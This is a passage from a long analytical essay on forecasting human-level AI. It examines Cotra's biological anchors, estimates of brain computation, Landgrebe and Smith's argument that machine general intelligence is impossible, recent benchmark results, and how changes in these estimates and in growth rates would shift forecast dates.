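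With a much faster algorithm for counting solutions, simulating entanglement across many neurons might be slow but no longer hopeless. According to Meichanetzidis and colleagues, if counting took only *quasi-polynomial* time, such as n<sup>log n</sup>, no quantum computer could have more than a quasi-polynomial advantage over classical ones. For *n* = 100, n<sup>log n</sup> is about 2e13, compared with 1e30 for 2<sup>n</sup>. The algorithms of 2026 are far slower than quasi-polynomial.

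## Finding a working program without copying the brain

A program that does the brain's tasks with a practical amount of computing power might exist without anybody ever finding it. This does not require quantum effects, uncomputable processes or new physics. Someone can accept both the physical Church–Turing thesis and the efficient-simulation claim and still expect forecasts of human-level AI to fail because nobody will find the program.

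### Turing's thousand years

Turing (1950) described a small program for the Manchester computer. The program used 1,000 units of storage and, given a sixteen-figure number, returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the result for an untried number, and suggested that a thousand years of watching would not be enough.

This is hard because there are so many possible programs. Even if each unit of storage held only one bit, there would be 2<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1e301, ways to fill the storage. A machine that tested 1e18 of them per second would test about 3e28 in a thousand years.

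Turing was answering people who thought that humans could not be machines because nobody had found the rules behind their behaviour. The Manchester program followed exact rules that an observer could not find either, so a failed search does not show that there are no rules. But the example suggests that watching people will not reveal the program in their heads, if they have one. Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues (2017), in *The difficult legacy of Turing’s wager*, apply the example to neuroscience and conclude that a complete mathematical description of the brain is not in sight. They call the project time-consuming but not impossible, and point out that measurements inside the brain narrow the search, just as measuring the charge on parts of the Manchester computer would leave fewer programs to consider.

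AI developers have an easier problem, because they only need to find a program that does the same tasks as a brain, not recover the one the brain runs. Those tasks also tend to have more regularity than the Manchester program, whose earlier replies apparently gave no clue to the next. Photographs of cats, for example, have a lot in common, so a program trained on many of them can recognise a cat in a new one.

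Turing thought AI could be developed without first describing the brain. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity then ranged from 1e10 to 1e15 binary digits, and he expected 1e9 to be enough for a machine to pass as human in typed conversation. He thought existing machines were probably fast enough, so the main problem was programming. At his own rate of 1,000 digits a day, sixty people would need about fifty years to write a program that long. He proposed writing a much simpler "child machine" and teaching it instead. The experimenter would try different machines and keep the changes that helped, much as evolution does. He argued that this should be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change likely to fix it.

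### How hard the search could be

Kalai suggested that finding an efficient program could take exponential resources. A blind search would certainly be hopeless, because there are 2<sup>1,000,000,000</sup> possible billion-bit programs.

Training a neural network is a guided search. After each batch of examples, the training program calculates for every parameter whether a small increase would make the network's answers better or worse, then adjusts all the parameters at once. This works only if small improvements lead towards a good program. They don't for a well-designed cipher, because a key that is nearly right produces output as useless as that of any other wrong key. Kalai's suggestion would be correct if human abilities were like ciphers in this respect.

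Evolution is some evidence that a search can find a working program without copying the brain. It produced the human brain by keeping small improvements, without a designer, and Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems involved performed about 1e41 FLOP. If brains can be simulated with a reasonable amount of computation, a search of roughly that size has succeeded at least once. That total excludes the computation needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that intelligent observers only find themselves on planets where evolution produced intelligence, however rare such planets are. The search on Earth may therefore have been extremely lucky, and a typical one could take far longer.

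Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains how Cotra's method accounts for our not knowing how to build an AI. Someone with no idea how to design a mind could in principle re-run evolution with an enormous amount of computation. The forecast therefore counts this ignorance as extra training computation, which falls as algorithms improve.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that computing power cannot replace missing ideas so smoothly. If it could, he argues, someone using only the methods of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo with 8 to 16 times its computing power. Paul Christiano's comparison of chess programs partly supports him. With modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, but more hardware could not bring the old algorithms up to the standard of 2015. Shulman replied that researchers with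 more computing power can run more experiments and so find better methods. If he is right, cheaper computing helps even when nobody yet knows a method that will work.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think the search will never succeed. In their October 2026 paper, they argue roughly as follows.

1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. Without an adequate model of a system, no amount of computation will reproduce its behaviour.
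2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate model of such a system. A simulation of a brain from basic physics would need the right equations and the starting state of about 1e26 interacting particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information.
4. Machine learning cannot supply the model, because complex systems are *non-ergodic* and data about their past do not represent their future.
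5. General intelligence in machines is therefore impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith say that no one will ever know the equations for a brain. They are strict materialists, and they do not claim that the brain's dynamics would be uncomputable if people knew them. According to *Toward a formal theory for computing machines*, a Turing machine can simulate every physical system "whose defining equations are known". Their objection is that the brain's equations will stay unknown, so evidence for the physical Church–Turing thesis does not answer it.

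The first premise is true if "model" means any mathematical rule that a program follows, but that rule need not describe a brain. A chess program, for example, contains a model of chess rather than of a chess player. In their 2022 book, Landgrebe and Smith argued that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence was to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), Rapaport objects that most AI researchers want a program that produces the right results, whether or not it works as the brain does.

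On the second premise, Simon (2023) lists seven features that the book attributes to complex systems, including chaos, a steady supply of energy, and parts whose functions change. Simon doubts that a healthy brain has all of them, since researchers still debate how chaotic it is. Rapaport points out that the book comes close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model well enough to predict. On that definition, calling the brain complex assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. The book also relies on a textbook by Stefan Thurner and co-authors, who describe complex systems as algorithmic and reject the view that they are incomprehensible.

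The third premise is plausible for a simulation that tracks every particle, but an emulation would need that much detail only if scale separation failed. The premise is also much more plausible for copying a particular brain than for building something equally capable. Simon illustrates this difference with hurricanes. Meteorologists may never predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave like hurricanes in general.

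Landgrebe and Smith reply that even a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single path through a changing world, and would not predict what happens next in that world. People have the same limits, and accountants still do their jobs without a predictive model of the whole economy.

Some of Landgrebe and Smith's earlier wording left open whether the obstacle is permanent. In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022), Smith said that overcoming it would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus, which would be very hard but not impossible. Rapaport found the same ambiguity in their book, where they often write that no *known* or *existing* mathematics can model complex systems and then conclude that nothing could. In the 2026 paper, they write that they do not think the human mind can create the necessary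 mathematics, even with optimisation algorithms, but they do not prove this.

### Non-ergodic processes

A process is ergodic if one long run of it gives the same averages as many separate runs. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average across many players grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, a typical player who began with $100 has about 50 cents, while the average is about $13,000 because a few players were extremely lucky.

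After a few dozen rounds of this gamble, a program can estimate the multipliers and their probabilities, then calculate both averages. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example is much simpler than a real complex system, but it still shows that some non-ergodic processes can be learned.

A program can also adapt while a non-ergodic process is running. Suppose a factory makes two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, and gives each player one coin at random. Across all players, half the tosses are heads, but no single player's tosses approach that average in the long run. After ten tosses, though, a player can almost always tell which coin they have. Language models do something similar when they use the beginning of a conversation to infer what the user wants later.

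The argument depends on a different claim, that the situations a machine meets after training come from a different distribution from those it trained on. Landgrebe and Smith are right that success on the training distribution does not guarantee success on the new one, but the machine may still succeed. People's past experience gives them no guarantee either, yet Landgrebe and Smith hold that human brains respond well to new situations "without any preparation". Most adults have had decades of preparation, on top of whatever evolution built in. This suggests that learning from the past can prepare a physical system for many new situations.

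Simon also questions how well people cope with the hardest cases. Nobody copes with a hurricane by intuition, and imperfect computer models are among the best tools for dealing with one. If those models are good enough for people, a machine should not need perfect ones either.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests with constantly renewed data, kept out of training, will show that machines cannot cope with sequences absent from their training material. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to such a test. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes it as measuring how efficiently AI agents learn unfamiliar interactive environments. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model of that name scored 99.9%. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said the model beat the foundation's human baseline for efficient use of actions on 96% of the levels.

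MindStudio points out that OpenAI compared this score with scores from older models tested under less favourable conditions. It also notes that the ARC Prize team does not treat a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence. Most jobs are also longer and less clearly defined than these levels. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the prediction, because the model had to work out each environment by acting in it.

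### Which forecasts need the missing model

The objection applies most directly to whole-brain emulation. A lack of measurements has already delayed emulation of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons.

Cotra's anchors use only the brain's size, so the objection affects them through the amount of computation training requires. If the search took a thousand times as much computation as Cotra's formula allows, the estimate of training FLOP would rise a thousandfold, while the estimate of brain FLOP/s would stay the same. If no training method worked, no amount of computation would be enough.

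### Whether brain-like function needs brain-like hardware

Chirimuuta's argument that brains are practically medium dependent suggests that any sufficiently complete description of the brain may take too much computation to run on digital hardware. Digital hardware can run artificial neural networks, but Chirimuuta considers them far from complete descriptions of the brain, partly because they learn at very different rates from animals.

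Chirimuuta draws on a 1989 comparison of computers and brains by Michael Conrad, who argued that making computers programmable has a drawback. A programmable machine has to keep its function separate from its material, since otherwise every new program would require new hardware. Brains never had to run programs written by others, and their cells change physically as an animal learns.

This is a good reason to expect a copied brain to run inefficiently on a digital computer. But because digital computers are programmable, AI developers can train one system to do a task and then copy its parameters to thousands of other machines, whereas every human accountant has to train separately.

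Machines, too, often depend on particular hardware. Chirimuuta notes that a mechanical computer of Charles Babbage's kind could run Microsoft Word in principle, but nobody could build one big and fast enough to do it. Modern deep learning may also be practical only on specialised chips. In these cases the hardware affects how many resources a program needs, so the important question for a forecaster is how many resources a digital system needs to do the task, rather than to copy the brain.

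Current prices are only a rough guide, but they give no sign that digital hardware makes intellectual work unaffordable. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 on each task in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of nine tests. That is about $35 an hour, close to average hourly pay in the United States. This is not a direct comparison of productivity, because a person might take much more or less time on the same tasks.

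Chirimuuta's standard of completeness also requires more than a forecast of task performance does. Pocket calculators, for example, replaced human clerks at arithmetic without reproducing any of their other capacities.

### Learning tasks without a theory of the brain

Developers have trained programs to do many tasks without first working out how the brain does them. To train a language model, they have a network predict what comes next in a passage of text and adjust its parameters to make the actual continuation more likely. Later they give it problems and reinforce the methods that lead to good answers. This process is closer to Turing's child machine than to whole-brain emulation. The network learns from text that human brains produced, but developers don't need to measure the neurons in those brains.

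Mathematicians have proved that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that this does not show training will find the right parameters. Evidence that training finds useful programs has to come from what the trained systems can do.

In *Intelligence. And what computers still can’t do*, Landgrebe and Smith describe language models as merely computing the most likely sequence of symbols, without knowing or understanding anything. Even if they are right, this does not show which tasks the models will fail. In a footnote to the 2026 paper, they accept that language models are very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully.

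### Performance on paid work

The Remote Labor Index measures how well AI agents do real freelance projects, including architectural drawings, graphic design and animation. Human reviewers compare each result with a professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's version is at least as good. DoNews' *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026) reports that the best score was 2.5% when the index began in October 2025. The record later rose to 4.17%, and Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November, according to results released with Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

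The best score rose more than sixteenfold in just over a year, on work people had been willing to pay for. This is strong evidence that the search for working programs has not stalled. But the model still did worse than the professional on almost three projects in five.

Epoch AI tested models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. Hong repeated the exercise with six models in November (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but none of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

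These results are compatible with the Remote Labor Index. A freelance client usually specifies a finished product, while Epoch AI's tasks require a worker to gather context and decide what matters. An employer may have no use for a report that earns 82% of the marks if the missing part is its main finding. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the key findings in research tasks. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which would make it hard to improve by checking their own drafts. These weaknesses show that developers have not yet found a program that can replace this kind of employee, but none of them suggests that the work requires a process digital computers cannot carry out.

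### Doubts about benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith think benchmark scores misrepresent progress. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real problems in public software. The best models scored nearly 80%, but OpenAI stopped reporting the results in February 2026. Some models could reproduce reference solutions from memory, which suggests the solutions had been in their training data. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer test with private software and harder tasks, leading models at first scored about 23%.

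OpenAI also examined 138 of the problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Landgrebe and Smith count this against the benchmark, and it does make the scores less reliable. But tests that reject correct solutions lower a model's score, which is the opposite of the effect of memorised answers.

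They make the more general point that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it (Goodhart's law). Developers can train on material that resembles a test or publish only their best results. Hong and colleagues add that most benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to grade, which helps explain why the economic effects of AI have grown more slowly than its scores.

The Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's tests avoid some of these problems because people judge complete pieces of work. But presentation can sway those judges, and developers can target these tests too. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that flawed benchmarks do not prove their case, and that models keep improving, though more modestly, on tests designed to prevent memorisation. Their argument requires progress to stop short of human performance, and none of these results shows where it would stop.

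### Forecasts from trends in AI performance

Some forecasters extrapolate from the performance of AI systems instead of using estimates based on the brain. METR, a research group that tests AI models, published a well-known method in 2025. Its researchers timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, that took between a few seconds and several hours. They ran AI models on the same tasks and estimated the task length, in human time, at which each model would succeed half the time. This length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and reached about an hour by early 2025.

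A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 7.4 doublings from one hour. If task length keeps doubling every seven months, models would reach month-long tasks in the middle of 2029. METR also found signs of a faster trend in 2024, and doubling every four months would move the date to the second half of 2027.

The calculation does not use an estimate of brain FLOP/s, so errors in such estimates cannot affect it. It has other weaknesses, however, because most employers need a worker to succeed much more than half the time, and METR's tasks were tidier than most jobs.

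Other forecasters could use a broader measure, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. A single trend line can therefore hide differences between kinds of work, and forecasters still have to decide what score corresponds to human-level performance.

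The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All its forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Before the update, the forecaster who expected it soonest gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The group's forecasters now put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Such a speedup could also help researchers find better programs sooner.

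Forecasts like these depend only on the task claim, so an uncomputable process in neurons would not affect them if programs could do research without it. If some part of research did require that process, and no program could substitute for it, models would stop improving at that part, however good they became at the rest.

If progress slowed, forecasters would probably not know why at first, because it could also slow for lack of money, chips or good training data. They cannot tell from past performance which of these limits is closest, so an extrapolation is only as reliable as the assumption that whatever has driven progress will continue.

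## How far the estimates and dates would move

If matching a brain took a thousand times more computation than Carlsmith thought, training an AI would take about 250,000 times more on Cotra's formula. This would delay the median date by about two decades on the trends Cotra assumed in 2020, or by five to eight years on the growth rates of 2026. Both estimates assume that an AI has to do about as much computation as the brain it matches, and AI progress since 2020 gives some reason to doubt that.

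### From brain FLOP/s to training computation

In the formula F × H × K × P^α, a higher brain estimate raises both the model's computation, *F*, and its number of parameters, *P*, because Cotra sets *P* at about a thirtieth of *F*. With her values of 1,700 for *K* and about 0.8 for α, the formula becomes

Train FLOP = F × H × 1,700 × (F/30)^0.8,

which grows as F^1.8. Ten times more brain FLOP/s therefore means 10^1.8, or about 63, times more training computation. With a horizon of 30 seconds, raising *F* from 1e16 to 1e17 raises the total from about 2e32 to 1.3e34 FLOP.

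The ratio of thirty roughly fits the networks of 2020, but Cotra thought anything from 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second was possible. She also expected designers to try to get more computation out of each parameter, since a model with fewer parameters needs less data. If they could meet a higher brain estimate entirely by increasing the computation per parameter, ten times more brain FLOP/s would mean only ten times more training computation.

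The lifetime anchor rises only in proportion to brain FLOP/s. Cotra took the 1e24 FLOP that a brain performs in about 32 years and multiplied it, "somewhat arbitrarily", by about a thousand. One reason was that AI models needed far more data than people do. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, was trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. Another reason was that human inventions tend to cost 1e3 to 1e5 times as much to make as their natural counterparts.

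The genome anchor also rises only in proportion, as does the evolution anchor if worms' neurons need more computation too.

These differences matter when the factor is large. If the estimate of brain FLOP/s rose by a factor of a million, the medium-horizon anchor would go from 3e34 to 2e45 FLOP, but the genome anchor only from 1e33 to 1e39. Researchers would then have a strong reason to look for compact designs, and Cotra's weights for the anchors would need revising. The delays below are based on the medium-horizon anchor alone. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that dropping all the other anchors barely changes the forecast.

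### Growth rates in 2020 and in 2026

Dividing the extra orders of magnitude of computation by the number that projects gain each year converts them into years. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra assumed that from 2025 onwards the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

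Together, these trends multiply what a project can do by about 2.5 each year. If spending starts at $1 billion in 2025, it reaches its ceiling in the early 2040s. Growth then falls to about 1.8-fold a year, or a quarter of an order of magnitude.

By 2052, a dollar would buy about 7e20 FLOP and spending would be capped at about $500 billion, so one project could afford roughly 4e32 FLOP. Better algorithms could make this equivalent to up to 1,800 times as much computation with 2020 algorithms, or 7e35 FLOP, although Cotra capped algorithmic improvement at a different level for each anchor. A total of 7e35 FLOP is enough for the medium-horizon anchor, and 2052 was the median date in Cotra's model.

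Growth has been much faster than this. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, and AI chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of how fast better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance, which give halving times of six to eight months. If that improvement is taken as threefold a year, it combines with the fivefold growth in computation to give fifteenfold a year, or 1.2 orders of magnitude.

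The largest training run in Epoch AI's records, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), used about 5e26 FLOP. Five years of threefold annual improvement in algorithms make that equivalent to about 1e29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The medium-horizon anchor is 5.4 orders of magnitude higher, and at the current rate developers would reach it around the start of 2030.

Spending can't grow this fast for long. If a $1 billion run became 3.5 times as expensive every year, it would cost more than $300 billion, about 1% of American GDP, within five years. After that, growth would come only from cheaper chips and better algorithms, and would slow to about 4.5-fold a year, or 0.65 orders of magnitude.

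### Delays by scenario

The factors in the table compare earlier estimates for each scenario with Carlsmith's preferred 1e15 FLOP/s. The 2020 column counts from 2052, after spending has reached its ceiling.

| Brain FLOP/s multiplied by | Scenario | Training computation multiplied by | Delay on 2020 assumptions | Delay at current rates | Delay at current rates, spending flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
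| 10 | Analog voltages updated every 0.1 milliseconds | 63 | 7 years | 1.5 years | 3 years |
| 1e3 | A 12-qubit cluster in each neuron, or every synapse updated each millisecond | 2.5e5 | 21 years | 5 years | 8 years |
| 1e6 | A deep network to imitate each neuron's dendrites | 6e10 | 60 years or more | 9 years | 17 years |
| 1e10 | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 1e18 | Over 100 years | 15 years | 28 years |

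The analog scenario matters least, and its factor of ten comes from shorter time steps, not greater precision. Simulating the 12-qubit clusters would take about 4e17 FLOP/s, which is closer to 400 times Carlsmith's figure than to 1,000 times. However, the 4e17 estimate allows only one FLOP per amplitude.

On the 2020 assumptions, the delays grow faster than the factors because Cotra expected computing prices to stop falling after six orders of magnitude, in about 2075. Her caps on algorithmic progress could lengthen the delays further. For an anchor that had already reached its cap, a tenfold higher brain estimate would delay the date by nearly 14 years instead of 7, and with the factors in the lower rows, perhaps nobody would ever train the model.

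If spending stops growing after 2030, the dates at current rates would be about 2033, 2038, 2047 and 2058. The 2058 date is not believable as a forecast, because algorithms would have to become about 6e17 times as efficient as they were in 2020. If an AI had to match a brain simulated with its full chemistry, it would be more reasonable to conclude that nobody will train such an AI on digital hardware.

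Some scenarios are too extreme for the table. Modeling every molecule would take 1e43 FLOP/s and add 50 orders of magnitude to the training computation. Simulating entanglement across many neurons has no fixed factor, because the computation required doubles with each additional qubit.

Kurzweil, who was considering the price of a computer as powerful as a brain, thought a hundredfold error in the brain estimate would move the date by about six years. For training, the same error makes the compute estimate wrong by a factor of 4,000, which takes 14 years to make up on the 2020 assumptions and three to six at current rates. The lifetime anchor grows only in proportion to the brain estimate, so its delays would be a little over half as long as those in the table if growth stays constant.

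### Uncertainty about the growth rates

The delays at current rates depend heavily on how fast algorithms improve, which is hard to measure. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates that they improve only 1.6-fold a year when the data and the size of the run stay fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a much higher rate, but for a different quantity, the computation needed to match an earlier model's abilities. If spending stayed flat, a brain estimate a thousand times higher would push the forecast date back 14 years at Gundlach's rate and less than 3 at MIRI's.

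*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the largest algorithmic improvements save more computation in larger training runs, and that progress for small models has been far slower than people assumed. If this pattern continues, better algorithms would partly offset a higher computation requirement, because they would save more in the larger runs needed to meet it. But nobody has tested the pattern on runs thousands of times larger than today's.

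Growth in computation may slow as well. About a third of the growth since 2018 has come from longer training runs, and Epoch AI expects that overall growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that current trends can continue until 2030, but that a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation or a shortage of chips or energy could end them sooner. The evidence that current growth rates will continue therefore covers only the next few years, while the larger delays in the table run for decades beyond that.

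### If no affordable program exists

A higher brain estimate delays a forecast, but the Gödel argument and the more extreme quantum theories suggest that no affordable classical program can do the tasks at all. A forecaster can treat this as a probability, *p*. Let *C*(*t*) be the original probability that the AI arrives by date *t*. The revised probability is (1 − p) × C(t), and the new median is the date at which

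(1 − p) × C(t) = 0.5.

If *p* is 5%, *C*(*t*) has to reach 0.5 ÷ 0.95, or about 53%, so the new median is the old 53rd percentile. The table applies the same calculation to the 2020 forecast, for which Epoch AI gives probabilities of 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

| *p* | New median, as a percentile of the old forecast | Probability by 2050 | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50th (2052) | 47% | 78% |
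| 5% | 53rd | 45% | 74% |
| 10% | 56th | 42% | 70% |
| 20% | 63rd | 38% | 62% |
| 36% | 78th (2100) | 30% | 50% |

A 5% chance that the task claim is false moves the median date by less than five years. It affects the late tail more, raising the probability that the AI has not arrived by 2100 from 22% to 26%. If the chance that the claim is false is above 36%, the median falls after 2100. If it is above 50%, there is no median date, because the AI probably never arrives. A critic who wants to move the median much by disputing the task claim therefore has to argue that the claim has a substantial chance of being false.

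The forecast may already include some of this doubt in the 10% that Cotra reserved for requirements above every anchor, a case in which she assumed transformative AI would not arrive this century. If a critic's 5% is part of that 10%, the dates don't change. Cotra thought a reserve of 25% was defensible too. Scaling down the other probabilities to allow for it would lower the chance by 2100 from 78% to 65% and move the median to the date that had been the 60th percentile. She couldn't see how anyone would defend 50% or more, partly because AI systems had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with far less computation than evolution used.

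### What happened to the 2020 forecast

Cotra's model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030. She rounded her own median to 2050, then brought it forward to 2040 in August 2022, as Hadshar reports in an analysis written with the Forecasting Research Institute.

That analysis also used forecasts from 80 *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of prediction, as inputs to Cotra's model. The institute had asked them in 2022 about computing prices, spending and algorithms. Their answers lowered the model's probability of affordable training by 2100 to 60%. They expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost about $35 million, whereas Cotra had assumed $1 billion for 2025. Hadshar notes that some of the superforecasters' figures were already wrong by 2023, although they were forecasting two years later than Cotra and for an earlier date.

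Cotra's largest error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, they improved about threefold a year, when she had expected about 1.3-fold. Her main evidence was a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no model can yet do. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 program was an easy task.

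An error in a growth rate compounds every year, unlike an error in the brain estimate. After six years, the difference between 1.3-fold and threefold progress a year would change training computation by a factor of about 150, as much as a 16-fold error in brain FLOP/s would. After thirty years, it would match a millionfold error in brain FLOP/s. Over the long run, the brain estimate that critics disputed therefore mattered less than the rate of progress, which Cotra said was the input she had researched least.

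*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that two later models, Tom Davidson's and Epoch AI's GATE, estimate the training requirement in the same way and add the speed-up from automating AI research. Davidson's version moved the median to 2043. Alexander reports that when John Crox put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025, the date became 2030. The simpler calculation above gives a similar date for the medium-horizon anchor, but it uses similar growth rates, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

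### The critics' record

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the method's best-known critics, rejected it in 2021. He distrusted the anchors and expected a new kind of AI whose advantages nobody could express as steady improvement in algorithms. He also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. Alexander reviewed the dispute on Astral Codex Ten in 2022 and called biological anchors a trick that might or might not work. In the 2026 retrospective, he judged that no such new kind of AI had appeared and that progress had mostly been as smooth and measurable as Cotra assumed. But he thought Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before 2050.

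Yudkowsky was also concerned about what people did with the forecast. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he cites Cotra's estimate as an example of the poor timelines that, in his view, controlled funding at Open Philanthropy. This is a separate question from whether the brain is a useful guide to computation, which it could be even if the forecast date is wrong.

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the result depended almost entirely on the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, and pointed out that Cotra had little evidence for the rate of algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra's model assumed and that its results were too certain because it used single values for such rates. Alexander credits both with identifying the model's weak point. A formal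 sensitivity analysis, with a range of values for each rate, might have revealed it in 2020.

Another criticism concerns Cotra's decision to multiply brain FLOP/s by ten to get *F*. *Open Thread 422* quotes David Schneider-Joseph, who noticed that she compared human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they are weak evidence about AI designs in 2020. An error in this factor has the same effect on the neural-network anchors as an equal error in the brain estimate. If AI designs needed no more computation than the brain, the training requirement would be 63 times lower.

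Criticisms of the evolution anchor involve much larger numbers. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collected estimates of the computation needed to re-run evolution with the environment included. One critic's estimates for the environment ranged from 5e27 FLOP to 4e29 or more, and both figures are negligible beside the anchor's original 1e41. Another critic's simulation of every molecule on Earth would take 1e60 FLOP. Even raising the anchor to 1e60 would hardly change the median date, because the anchor has a weight of only 10% and the computation affordable in 2052 is already about five orders of magnitude below the anchor's original centre. The change would mainly reduce the probability that human-level AI arrives late in the century.

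### Why results from AI systems now count for more

Cotra let evidence from AI override the brain estimates. She reasoned that if a training run as large as AlphaStar's could produce a transformative model, some company would probably have done it. So she assigned no probability to requirements below AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP and reduced the probability of requirements between that and 1e27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability. Forecasters can now apply the same kind of reasoning to very high estimates, because they can see what much larger runs have achieved.

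One of Cotra's examples provides a rough test. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a model smaller than a mouse's brain, with 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, about 3e9 parameters and a horizon of one hour. The formula gives about 2e25 FLOP, which would have cost $200 million in 2020.

The unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 pose a similar problem, and by autumn 2026 GPT-6 Astra had beaten the human baseline on almost all levels. If the trends in computation and algorithms continued after Grok 4, the largest training runs by then were equivalent to about 4e30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Cotra's original estimate is well below that.

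If neurons, including those of mice, needed a million times more computation than Carlsmith estimated, and AI had to match them, the formula would require about 1e36 FLOP for the same skill, hundreds of thousands of times more than developers had. Even with a horizon of one second instead of an hour, it would require about 4e32 FLOP. A brain estimate a thousand times higher than Carlsmith's gives about 5e30 FLOP, close to what was available, so the test does not rule out that estimate.

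The test is approximate, because the environments are simpler than many video games and a skill of this kind may need a smaller model than Cotra assumed. It also tests two claims together, that neurons are a million times harder to simulate and that programs must do what neurons do. The first could be true even if the second is false. Whichever claim is wrong, a forecast of when AI can do people's jobs should not raise the training requirement by the full amount of the increase in the brain estimate.

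Results from AI systems also bear on *p*. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 5% chance that no affordable program can do people's tasks, and thinks AI's success at research mathematics and paid freelance work was four times as likely if such a program exists as if none does. Then *p* falls to about 1.3%. The factor of four is illustrative, and someone who thinks the remaining tasks are of a different kind would choose a smaller one.

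Forecasters can now estimate the training requirement without using brain FLOP/s. Epoch AI's "Direct Approach" uses measured relationships between a network's computation and its performance to estimate an upper limit on the computation a transformative model needs. By 2023, Ahuja and Schmidt considered the biological anchors less informative than they had been two years earlier, because forecasters could extrapolate from the growing abilities of AI systems instead.

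Brain estimates could still matter for work that AI does poorly. If models kept improving at most tasks but not at, say, judging which research questions are worth asking, one explanation would be that people use far more computation for this than the models have. A higher estimate of brain FLOP/s would make that explanation more plausible. Developers could test it by training larger models and seeing whether they got better at the task.
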